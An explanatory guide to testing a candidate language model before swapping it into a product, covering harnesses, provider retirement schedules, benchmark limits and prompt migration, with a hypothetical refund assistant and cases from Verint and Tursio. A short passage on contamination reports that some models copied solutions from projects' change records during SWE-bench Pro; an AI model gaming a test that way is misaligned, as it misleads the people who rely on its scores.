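# Evaluating a new language model before putting it into a product

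## The decision to adopt a new model and the evidence behind it

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text in reply to text. Companies use these models to build products such as customer chatbots, coding tools, and systems that search a firm's documents and draft an answer. Most of these companies pay a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to a model instead of training one themselves. Their software sends the provider a request whenever the product needs a reply.

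Providers often release new models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, lists three more general-purpose Gemini 4 models by 18 November. Everyone with a product on an older model then has to decide whether to switch. The *candidate* is the new model, and the *incumbent* is the model the product uses now. The candidate has to match the standard set by the incumbent.

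### A product is a model plus a harness

The *harness* around a model consists of the prompts (standing instructions sent with each request), the tools the model can call, the retrieval step that looks up relevant documents, the code that parses the output, and the rules for retrying after a failure. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who tests an "agent", a model that acts through tools, is testing the model and harness together.

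*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software company Verint had to replace the model behind a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for contact-centre staff. The team's harness accepted replies only in XML, a format that marks each part of a text with tags. Two OpenAI models could not produce the format consistently, so the team dropped them before scoring their answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the team added examples of correct output to the prompt. It became the main replacement, though the team might well have dropped it too if they had kept the old prompt.

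Settings also matter, such as the *reasoning effort* setting on many models, which controls how much they work on a problem before answering. When Casey and colleagues switched on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, the share of answers with stock phrases such as "according to" rose from 2.1% to 7.5% on their own test set. The set was small, so the rise amounts to a handful of answers, but they left the mode off because of it.

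### An example: the refund assistant

A hypothetical online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a rented model. The harness gives the model the shop's refund policy and four tools: look up an order, verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of up to $100, and pass the conversation to staff. Refunds above $100 go to staff. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week, and about 500 of them concern refunds.

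A candidate model can beat the incumbent on every published test and still make this product worse. It might write a friendly sentence before a tool call, which could prevent the parser from reading the call, so the customer sees "I've refunded your order" but no money moves. Or it might be more likely than the incumbent to grant a refund after the 30-day limit when a customer describes hardship. Each of these is a *regression*, something the incumbent did correctly that the candidate does wrong or less reliably. A refund to someone who never proved their identity would be a *blocking failure*, serious enough to stop the release regardless of the other scores.

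### Who decides, and why they switch

Some companies, such as Anthropic, make both the model and the product. When Anthropic's tests of its coding tool, Claude Code, reveal a weakness, the product team can take it to the researchers who train the model. A company that rents its model can't do this, but it can change the harness or choose a different model. It also has more models to choose from. Verint's shortlist had models from Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and Alibaba, after internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing and hosting cost had removed many others.

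The obvious reason to switch models is to get better answers. Casey and colleagues also list lower cost, faster replies, the current model's poor performance in a new language, and expansion into a region where it is not available. They migrated because the provider was withdrawing their current model. They report that this has happened to them roughly every 12 months, each time affecting every product on the withdrawn model.

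### How long an incumbent lasts

Providers publish their retirement terms. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, and in practice gives little more. On 23 November 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. For newer models it lists the earliest possible retirement date, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI gives longer notice. On 11 June 2026 it told customers that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December.

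Many companies use the same models through a cloud platform, whose retirement dates can differ from the model maker's. When a model launches on Microsoft's Foundry platform, Microsoft sets its retirement date for 18 months later. Amazon changed the terms for its Bedrock platform this autumn. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, while AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees older ones at least 12 months.

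| Service | Minimum notice | What happens on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own platform | 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI, own platform | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail, though some customers can buy dedicated capacity |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days | Standard deployments move to the replacement by default; reserved capacity stops working |
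| AWS Bedrock, newer models | 6 months for most, 45 days for the rest | Requests fail |

When Google retires a model on its Gemini developer service, it often redirects requests to a newer one. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was answering requests for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September it wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated. On 2 November, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and on 1 December it began routing their traffic to newer models that reject some of the old request settings. A product that uses one of these models is therefore switched to a model its owner may never have tested, and the switch may break it.

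Automatic upgrades on Microsoft's platform carry a similar risk. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved regional deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. The new model had not been available on regional deployments until then, so customers could have tried it beforehand only on another deployment type. Customers can turn automatic upgrades off, but then the deployment stops working when its model is retired.

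Sixty days is not long to find candidates, adapt the harness, test, fix and test again. Candidates are also compared against the incumbent, which a team can't run once it is retired. AWS warns that customers who leave a retiring model idle for 15 days may lose access even earlier. A team should therefore run the incumbent on its full set of test cases and save the results well before the retirement date.

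### Four kinds of evidence

A *public benchmark* is a shared test of general ability for which developers publish many models' scores. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. Reading the scores takes little effort and helps a team decide which models to try, but the scores reveal little about the refund assistant. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, gives the similar example of an assistant that cancels orders. The benchmark has no access to the company's systems, so it cannot show whether the model picked the right order or waited for the cancellation to go through. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, would likewise use benchmarks to select models, but would judge whether a product is ready with tests in the company's own domain.

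In a *side-by-side comparison*, a person sees two models' answers to the same input and says which is better. This shows differences in tone, clarity and tact that are hard to write down as rules, but people have to repeat the work for each new candidate. According to an estimate on hamel.dev, one expert can review 20 to 50 outputs in 30 minutes. At that pace, 100 pairs, or 200 answers, take between two and five hours, and longer if several people have to agree.

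A *critical user journey* is the sequence of steps a user takes to do something the product must not get wrong, such as getting a refund for a broken kettle. A *journey test* automatically runs the whole product through those steps and checks the result. The best check is often an *end-state check*, which looks at the state of the system after the run and ignores what the model said about it. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the test passes if the database holds a reservation, whatever the agent told the customer.

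Ordinary code can do that kind of checking quickly and cheaply, but it cannot check whether a refusal was polite. For that, teams use a *model grader*, a language model that scores another model's output. The grader needs checking too. The best one that Casey and colleagues tried on their own test set accepted about 90% of the answers that people had judged correct, but also about 38% of those that people had judged wrong. To check a grader, hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 examples labelled by an expert for each type of failure.

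Journey tests take work to build, but a team can start small. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Once the tests exist, the team only has to rerun them and review the results for each new candidate. Anthropic's engineers say that teams with such tests can upgrade in days, while others face weeks of testing. They give no figures, and Anthropic benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but it is hard to doubt that the tests make upgrades faster. The team should keep the tests somewhere it controls, because testing services get retired too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard.

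In a *product trial*, people use the product with the candidate model for real or realistic tasks before general release. One form is the *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to the candidate or the incumbent and compares what they do. Only a trial can show whether customers rephrase, give up, or ask for a human. But trials are slow to reveal failures, and each failure in live traffic affects a real customer. If the shop sends a tenth of its traffic to the candidate, the candidate sees about 50 refund conversations a week. If it mishandles one in a hundred, the chance of a week without a failure is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%.

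The times below are rough guesses for a product the size of the refund assistant.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Main cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Is this candidate worth testing? | Almost none | An hour or two |
| Side-by-side comparison | Whose answers do people prefer? | Reviewers' time, for every candidate | Hours to days |
| Journey tests | Does the product still do what it must? | Building and maintaining the tests | Days or weeks to build, hours to run |
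| Product trial | How do people fare with it in use? | Staff time and risk to customers | Weeks |

### What the decision can be

The simplest outcome is to replace the incumbent model entirely. The candidate does not need to be perfect to justify this, because the incumbent is not perfect either. Casey and colleagues required each candidate to show a gain in correctness over the incumbent that was unlikely to be due to chance, with no marked rise in response time or in "I don't know" answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the correctness requirement, with an estimated gain of 10 percentage points on their own test set, but they rejected it because it was slower.

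A team can also switch models for only some tasks. Verint moved most of its traffic to Qwen3-32B but used Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for file processing, because Qwen3-32B could not take files. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best correctness, but it was in a high price tier and unavailable in three of the four non-US regions in the team's comparison. The shop might similarly let the candidate answer questions about delivery times and keep refunds on the incumbent. It would then have to maintain two models, each with its own retirement date.

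If the candidate fails in ways that look fixable, the team can adjust the harness and test again. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that methodically rewriting prompts restored all the reliability an application had lost when it changed models. Casey and colleagues rewrote their prompt for Nova 2 Lite by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original. The two findings are compatible because Nova 2 Lite already did better than the incumbent with the old prompt, so there was no loss to recover.

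The team can also keep its current model. If it was considering the switch to get a cheaper or better model, it only misses the improvement, and another candidate will come along soon. If the current model is being retired, the team can keep it only until a fixed date, which Microsoft, for one, does not extend. If no candidate has passed by then, the shop can still remove the assistant's refund tool and send those 500 conversations a week to its staff.

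## Using public benchmarks to choose candidates

On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning effort (Zhu, 2026, *One Capability or Many?*). No product team can test that many itself. Benchmark scores can cut the list to a handful of candidates, but they are much less reliable for picking the best of them.

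### What a score is

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of items, a harness that gives each item to the model, and a rule for marking the reply. The score is usually the percentage of items the model got right. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how this works for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the problem was fixed. It writes a change to the code. The harness then runs tests the model has not seen, and the model gets credit only if every test passes.

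Some organisations combine many benchmarks into one index. The research group Epoch AI has a general index and separate ones for mathematics and software engineering. Its *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra first on the general index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. These gaps are small, but most generations of Claude models have done better at software engineering than their general scores would suggest. A team that makes a coding tool should therefore have a Claude model on its shortlist, though it still has to find out which model works best in its own tool.

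### What general scores can predict

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

Zhu tested whether a model's average benchmark score helps predict its score on a test outside that average. The study used 96 model configurations that had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve stand in for paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line) and two tests from the τ-Bench family, in which the model holds a conversation while using tools. Zhu left out one of these four at a time and predicted its scores from each model's average on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variation among models, compared with 46%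 for a prediction from release date and model scale alone.

This is good evidence that a team can safely discard models with much lower scores. It is weaker evidence of how a model will perform in a product, because Zhu predicted benchmark scores, and the eleven predictors included the other three work-related tests.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested models in conditions closer to those of a real product. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions with one of 13 models, or with none, assigned at random. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali compared the models by release date and training compute rather than benchmark score, but newer models also tend to have higher scores. So large differences in general ability probably do affect users, though they may not affect every outcome.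 Having a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale, but people with newer models did not produce better work than people with older ones, even though the newer models did better work on their own.

General scores are much less useful for comparing two models that are close together. Zhu's typical prediction error was 0.47 standard deviations, measured against the spread of the 96 configurations. If the errors for two models are independent and roughly normal, the error in the predicted gap between them is 0.47 × √2, or about 0.67. A model with a predicted lead of two standard deviations is then better more than 99% of the time, but a model with a predicted lead of 0.1 is better only about 56% of the time, which is barely better than chance. That figure may be somewhat higher for two versions from the same company, because they probably share some strengths and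 weaknesses.

### What an average hides between close versions

Teams often have to choose between close versions of a model, because the obvious replacement for a model is its successor. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studies this case in detail with three OpenAI models. It compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and also GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol, since customers can skip a version.

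The study used 900 public items: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer. Each model received every item 50 times, for a total of 135,000 replies. Reasoning effort stayed at medium, and the requests for each item differed only in the model's name, as they would if a team upgraded its model without changing its harness.

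The researchers repeated each item to estimate how often each model got it right. They called an item reliably better or worse if that rate rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. For example, an item that went from 45 correct replies out of 50 to 30 would count as reliably worse. To check the method, they randomly shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, reran the whole analysis each time, and found no false changes.

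| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
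| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

On every benchmark, each upgrade improved performance on some items and worsened it on others. On IFBench, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on average, so a team that looked only at the average would have approved the switch. But the new model was reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts (8.3%). If those 25 resembled the refund assistant's most important requests, the upgrade would have been a mistake.

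Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench because it made more mistakes in the exact format, though it followed the instructions about as well. IFBench has a strict score and a loose one, which repeats each check after cleaning up the surface formatting of the reply. Sol's strict score was 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5's (60.7% against 64.6%), but its loose score was only 0.04 points lower. The gap between the strict and loose scores was 9.0 points for Sol and 5.1 for GPT-5.5.

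How much this matters depends on the product. A person reading a chat reply might not notice a stray line at the top, but the same line could stop the refund assistant's parser from reading a tool call. A team should look at strict scores if its harness needs exact output, but can give more weight to loose scores if its users only read the text.

To see what a team would have found by asking each question only once, Xu and Wu also picked one reply per item at random from each model. Across all nine comparisons, 202 items were reliably worse, but the single replies went from right to wrong on only 87 of them. The single replies also went from right to wrong on 88 items that were not reliably worse. A team usually can't find these regressions from a published score, because the score doesn't show which items the model got right.

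The percentages in the table are probably higher than most teams would see, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which these models still made mistakes, and many product requests are easier. They also studied only one company's models, using single questions and no tools. However, the data company Toloka also found regressions between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on business workflows. A team should still expect some regressions from any upgrade, including one that raises the average score on every benchmark.

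### Different tasks and wording

Benchmark scores most commonly fail to carry over because the product's task differs from the benchmark's. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on routine office work such as searching files, adding up sales from spreadsheets and querying a database. The test harness filled in new values for each question, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Most configurations attempted all 570 questions eight times. Rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and newer models from the Llama and Qwen families did not always beat older ones. Roig works for Kamiwaza, an AI vendor promoting its own benchmark, and most of the models were small ones that few teams would choose today. The finding is still believable, because adding up sales correctly every time is a different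 skill from answering graduate-level science questions.

The wording of a prompt can also affect how well a model performs. Xu and Wu cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues in which versions of GPT-4o followed instructions less accurately after the researchers paraphrased the prompts. Benchmark prompts are careful and complete, but the shop's customers write things like "kettle broke, want money back", often with no order number.

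### Answers in the training data

Benchmark items and their answers can end up in the text that companies use to train models, a problem known as *contamination*. A model can then get items right partly from memory, so its score overstates how well it will do on new problems.

Memorisation of its problems was one of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for what they had memorised about the benchmark's problems, with up to 15 turns of prompting. All three had memorised some of the material. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short piece of the problem description, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and fix of another problem from its ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them,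 the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes.

A model can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

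Keeping the items private reduces the risk. Epoch AI does this with nearly all of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it. There is little sign that this has helped OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the hardest tier, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could access and 55% of the 20 it could not. With so few problems in the second group, the difference could be chance.

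### Faulty items

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that many of its tests were wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. One problem asked for a diagram tool to show Python type hints, but the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail.

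The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had picked because the model struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, which is still enough to make comparisons between leading models unreliable. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and many of the problems still unsolved may have been impossible to solve fairly.

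OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones. A model can pass a broken task if the tests are too weak to reject an incomplete fix, or if it guesses or remembers what an unfair test requires.

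Benchmarks written by experts can also contain errors. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Before using a score, a team should check which version of the benchmark it comes from.

### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. You can still use it to rule out a weak model, but not to choose between strong ones. FrontierMath Tier 4 became saturated in 14 months. Mathematicians wrote its 50 research-level problems to be extremely hard, and Epoch AI suggested at launch that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The scores below come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), and from Epoch AI's posts, including *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

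| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

Some of the jump from 38% to 83% may come from the corrections, since Epoch AI fixed 12 problems and removed seven. Astra also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The corrected test has 41 private problems, so each is worth about 2.4 points, and a score of 97.6% is consistent with one wrong answer. A better model could score at most 2.4 points higher.

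Xu and Wu found the same problem with several benchmarks that teams often look at. Before their main study, they ran 30 items from each of several benchmarks ten times per model and counted the items that at least one of the three GPT models got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Omni-MATH hard had 21 such items, but GPQA Diamond had only eight, IFEval (an instruction-following test) had eight, and MMLU-Pro (a test of general knowledge) had two. On the other items, each model was almost always right or almost always wrong, which leaves little room for an upgrade to show a gradual gain or loss.

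A benchmark can also be too hard to be useful. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 unsolved mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero, so the results can't help anyone decide which of those four to try.

### Settings the product will not pay for

Some benchmark scores show what a model can do with a large budget, and a product may give it much less. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 for each problem, and FrontierMath lets a model use up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) on one question. A shop that uses a model to handle refunds can't spend anything like that on each request, and its customers won't wait that long.

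A model's benchmark score can vary widely with its reasoning setting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the organisation ARC Prize uses to test how well models learn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with reasoning off. The low setting also cost more than the highest, at about $38,000 for the full test compared with $26,000. A team can't safely guess the score or the cost at one setting from the results at another.

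The harness made an even bigger difference. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a harness that keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long histories. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score. A customer whose harness discards the reasoning after each step might get results closer to the lower scores Astra got without this harness.

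OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support the same conclusion. Results also changed substantially with the harness in *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), whose 852 tasks come from one company's real work sessions with AI agents.

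### A procedure for shortlisting

The steps below use scores to discard weak candidates and leave the finer choices to later tests. The margins are rules of thumb.

1. Pick two or three benchmarks close to what the product does. For the refund assistant, a τ-Bench test is a good choice because the model has to talk to someone while using tools. IFBench would help too, because the harness needs exact formats. The shop can ignore FrontierMath.

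2. Check each benchmark before relying on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends asking how old the tasks are relative to the model's training data, how well the tests reject wrong answers, and who ran the benchmark with what harness on what kind of tasks. The team should also drop a benchmark if the incumbent already scores above about 90%, or if nearly every model scores close to zero.

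3. Compare like with like. The team should take the incumbent's score and the candidates' scores from the same source and the same version of the benchmark, at a reasoning effort the product can afford. If it can find only a score at the highest effort, it should treat that as the most the model is likely to achieve.

4. Set a floor below the incumbent's score, and keep every candidate above it. About ten points below is reasonable for a benchmark with a few hundred items. *SQBench* (2026), for example, has 220 workplace tasks and runs each model once on each task. For a model that passes 60% of them, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 220), or about 3.3 points. The gap between two such models has a standard error of about 4.7 points if their results are independent, so chance alone could produce a gap of nine. The benchmark's own authors decline to read anything into small gaps in its ranking.

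5. Try the remaining candidates on a few of the product's own cases. The shop could replay 20 old refund conversations against a copy of its order system, so that no money moves. This takes an afternoon and should expose the worst mismatches, such as the trouble with XML that made Verint drop two models.

Scores from Artificial Analysis (2026) show how a floor works. On its version of a business-workflow benchmark from the software company Zapier, GPT-6 Astra scored 69%, Grok 4.6 67%, GLM-5.3 62% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60%. If the shop now uses GPT-5.6 Sol and sets a floor of 50%, it would keep the other three on its list and drop a model that scored 35%. If it took only the top scorer, it would never try GLM-5.3, which might be cheaper or better at refunds.

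If too many candidates meet the minimum score, the shop can keep the cheapest, the highest-scoring and one from a different provider. Three models that differ in these ways are more useful to test than three with nearly the same score.

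## Fitting prompts and surrounding software to the candidate

A shortlisted candidate usually starts at a disadvantage. Suppose the shop has spent a year adding a line to its refund prompt each time the incumbent got something wrong. Some of those lines correct mistakes the candidate doesn't make, and none correct mistakes that only the candidate makes. The shop's old test cases also favour the incumbent if the team kept editing the prompt until the incumbent passed them.

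### Why an old prompt can hold back a new model

An instruction that helped one model can make the next one perform worse. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic tells developers to remove the work-checking instructions they wrote for earlier models, because these make Claude Opus 5 check too much. An instruction in the shop's prompt to read the policy twice before refusing a refund might only make customers wait longer.

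An instruction can also stop working when the model changes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* calls the move from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 "mostly drop-in", but a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", which usually kept Fable 5.1 from thinking before it replied, did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium reasoning effort or above in Anthropic's tests. If a harness sets a tight limit on output length, the new model can use the whole limit for thinking and return no text.

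It is hard to guess whether a new model will need longer or shorter prompts. When the search company Tursio moved to GPT-4.1 in 2025, its prompts grew from a few lines to a page. More recent advice mostly favors shorter prompts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting again from the smallest prompt that works, and its *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of OpenAI's own coding tests and cut costs by 33–67%. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its more advanced models, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

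Prompts can also change which model comes first. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) ranked five models on eight sets of tasks, first with one shared prompt and then with instructions tuned automatically for each model. It compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order stays the same, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when the order reverses. Tau averaged 0.23, so on average only about six of the ten pairs of models kept their order. On a set of school maths problems, a small open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place. On a simple task, sorting users' requests into three categories, the ranking hardly changed (0.95).

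The models date from 2024, and because the researchers tuned each one only once per task, luck may explain some of the changes in ranking. But *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found the same effect with newer models. After tuning, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started ahead of it. Old prompts can still work well with a new model, as Casey and colleagues found at Verint.

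### The same upgrade under two prompts

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) examines what happens when a team changes the model but keeps the prompt. The models graded how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as correct if it exactly matched a human's. The researchers used two existing prompts. With UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. With EXAM, a model first writes a set of questions for each query, then the model under test rates how well the passage answers each one, and those ratings determine the grade. The researchers reused the same questions for every version in a model family, so that only the grading could change.

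| Upgrade | Prompt | Correct grades, 2019 data | Correct grades, 2020 data | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |
| | EXAM | 39.0% to 45.1% | 50.4% to 51.4% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 42.7% to 47.6% | 44.2% to 53.3% | 4.8% |
| | EXAM | 44.8% to 52.2% | 52.9% to 54.1% | 11.5% |

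The last column combines both years. The paper describes these rates as shares of the grades the older model got right, but they match the accuracy figures only if they are shares of all passages graded. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini with UMBRELA misgraded roughly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

Neither prompt was safer in general. EXAM led to fewer regressions than UMBRELA in the GPT upgrade but more in the Gemini upgrade. The better prompt also depended on the model: UMBRELA was clearly better with GPT-4o Mini, and EXAM was clearly better with GPT-5 Mini. A team that moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini and kept UMBRELA would have lost about 20 points of accuracy. Switching to EXAM would have recovered about half of that, but staying with GPT-4o Mini and UMBRELA would still have been more accurate.

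The study covers a single task, and exact agreement is a strict standard, since a 2 in place of a 3 counts as wrong. But the task is close to what a model grader does. A team that upgrades its grader at the same time as its product has to check the grader against human labels again.

### Direct replacement or tuned comparison

A team can reasonably test a candidate in two ways. A *direct-replacement test* measures how well the product works when the team swaps in the candidate and changes only what is needed for requests to work. A *tuned comparison* measures how well the product works after the team has spent a fixed amount of effort adapting the prompts and surrounding software to the candidate.

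The direct test is the right one when nobody will adapt the harness, for example because a cloud platform will switch the model automatically or because the feature is too minor to justify the work. It is also a sensible first run for every candidate. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* recommends running existing prompts unchanged to get a baseline. For some products, this test may be enough. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* advises keeping the old prompts if they are short and explicit and the work does not rely heavily on tools or research. The refund assistant relies on its tools, so this advice doesn't apply to it.

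Even a direct test needs some care with settings. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium reasoning effort by default and Claude Fable 5.2 at high. If a team using Opus tests Fable as a replacement without setting the effort, Fable would reason at a higher effort and cost more to run. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends keeping the current effort setting where the new model supports it. GPT-6 Astra can't run with reasoning off, so a team that has it off now should start at low.

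A tuned comparison makes sense when the team would adapt the harness before release anyway, as it probably would for a model it expects to run for a year. Tuning takes days or weeks, so the team should tune for only two or three candidates. It should not choose them on direct scores alone, because a low-scoring candidate may have one fault that is easy to fix, as Qwen3-32B did with XML at Verint.

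The team should set the tuning budget before it sees any results. For the refund assistant, three working days and ten versions of the prompt per candidate would be reasonable. Without a limit, people tend to keep working on the model they like until it wins and give up early on the others. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems improve a harness, also sets a limit. It gives each system a fixed number of trial runs and no access to the final test.

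If the incumbent will remain available, the team should give it the same tuning budget as the candidate. Some changes, such as a clearer statement of the refund policy, would help any model, and the team might otherwise credit the candidate with an improvement it could have made without switching. If the provider is about to retire the incumbent, tuning it further is a waste of time.

### How Tursio moved its prompts

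Tursio's software turns plain-English questions into database queries, making an average of 33 model calls per question. The company built it on GPT-4-32k and moved to GPT-4.5-preview when OpenAI announced the older model's retirement. It then had to move again, to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would retire the preview model. *Prompt Migration*, which Tursio published in July 2025, describes what went wrong and how the company now handles model changes.

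With the old prompts, GPT-4-32k passed 100% of Tursio's regression tests, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. Those few failures were enough to break the company's automated release process. Both newer models invented column names and misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. GPT-4.1 often left out steps that the user had only implied, such as sorting by date when someone asked for a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview also returned output in a format the parser could not read.

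Tursio then built a set of 110 questions based on hundreds of customers' workloads. The easy questions use common database operations, and the moderate ones reword them or repeat questions that had failed before. The hard ones leave something unsaid, as in "List employees having more than 5 tasks over last two months." The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the 110 questions on the new model to find the tasks that fail.
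2. Rewrite the prompts for those tasks.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide to decide how to rewrite them.
4. Run the questions again, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they all pass.
5. Run the regression tests that protect current customers. If any fail, add to the 110 questions and start again.

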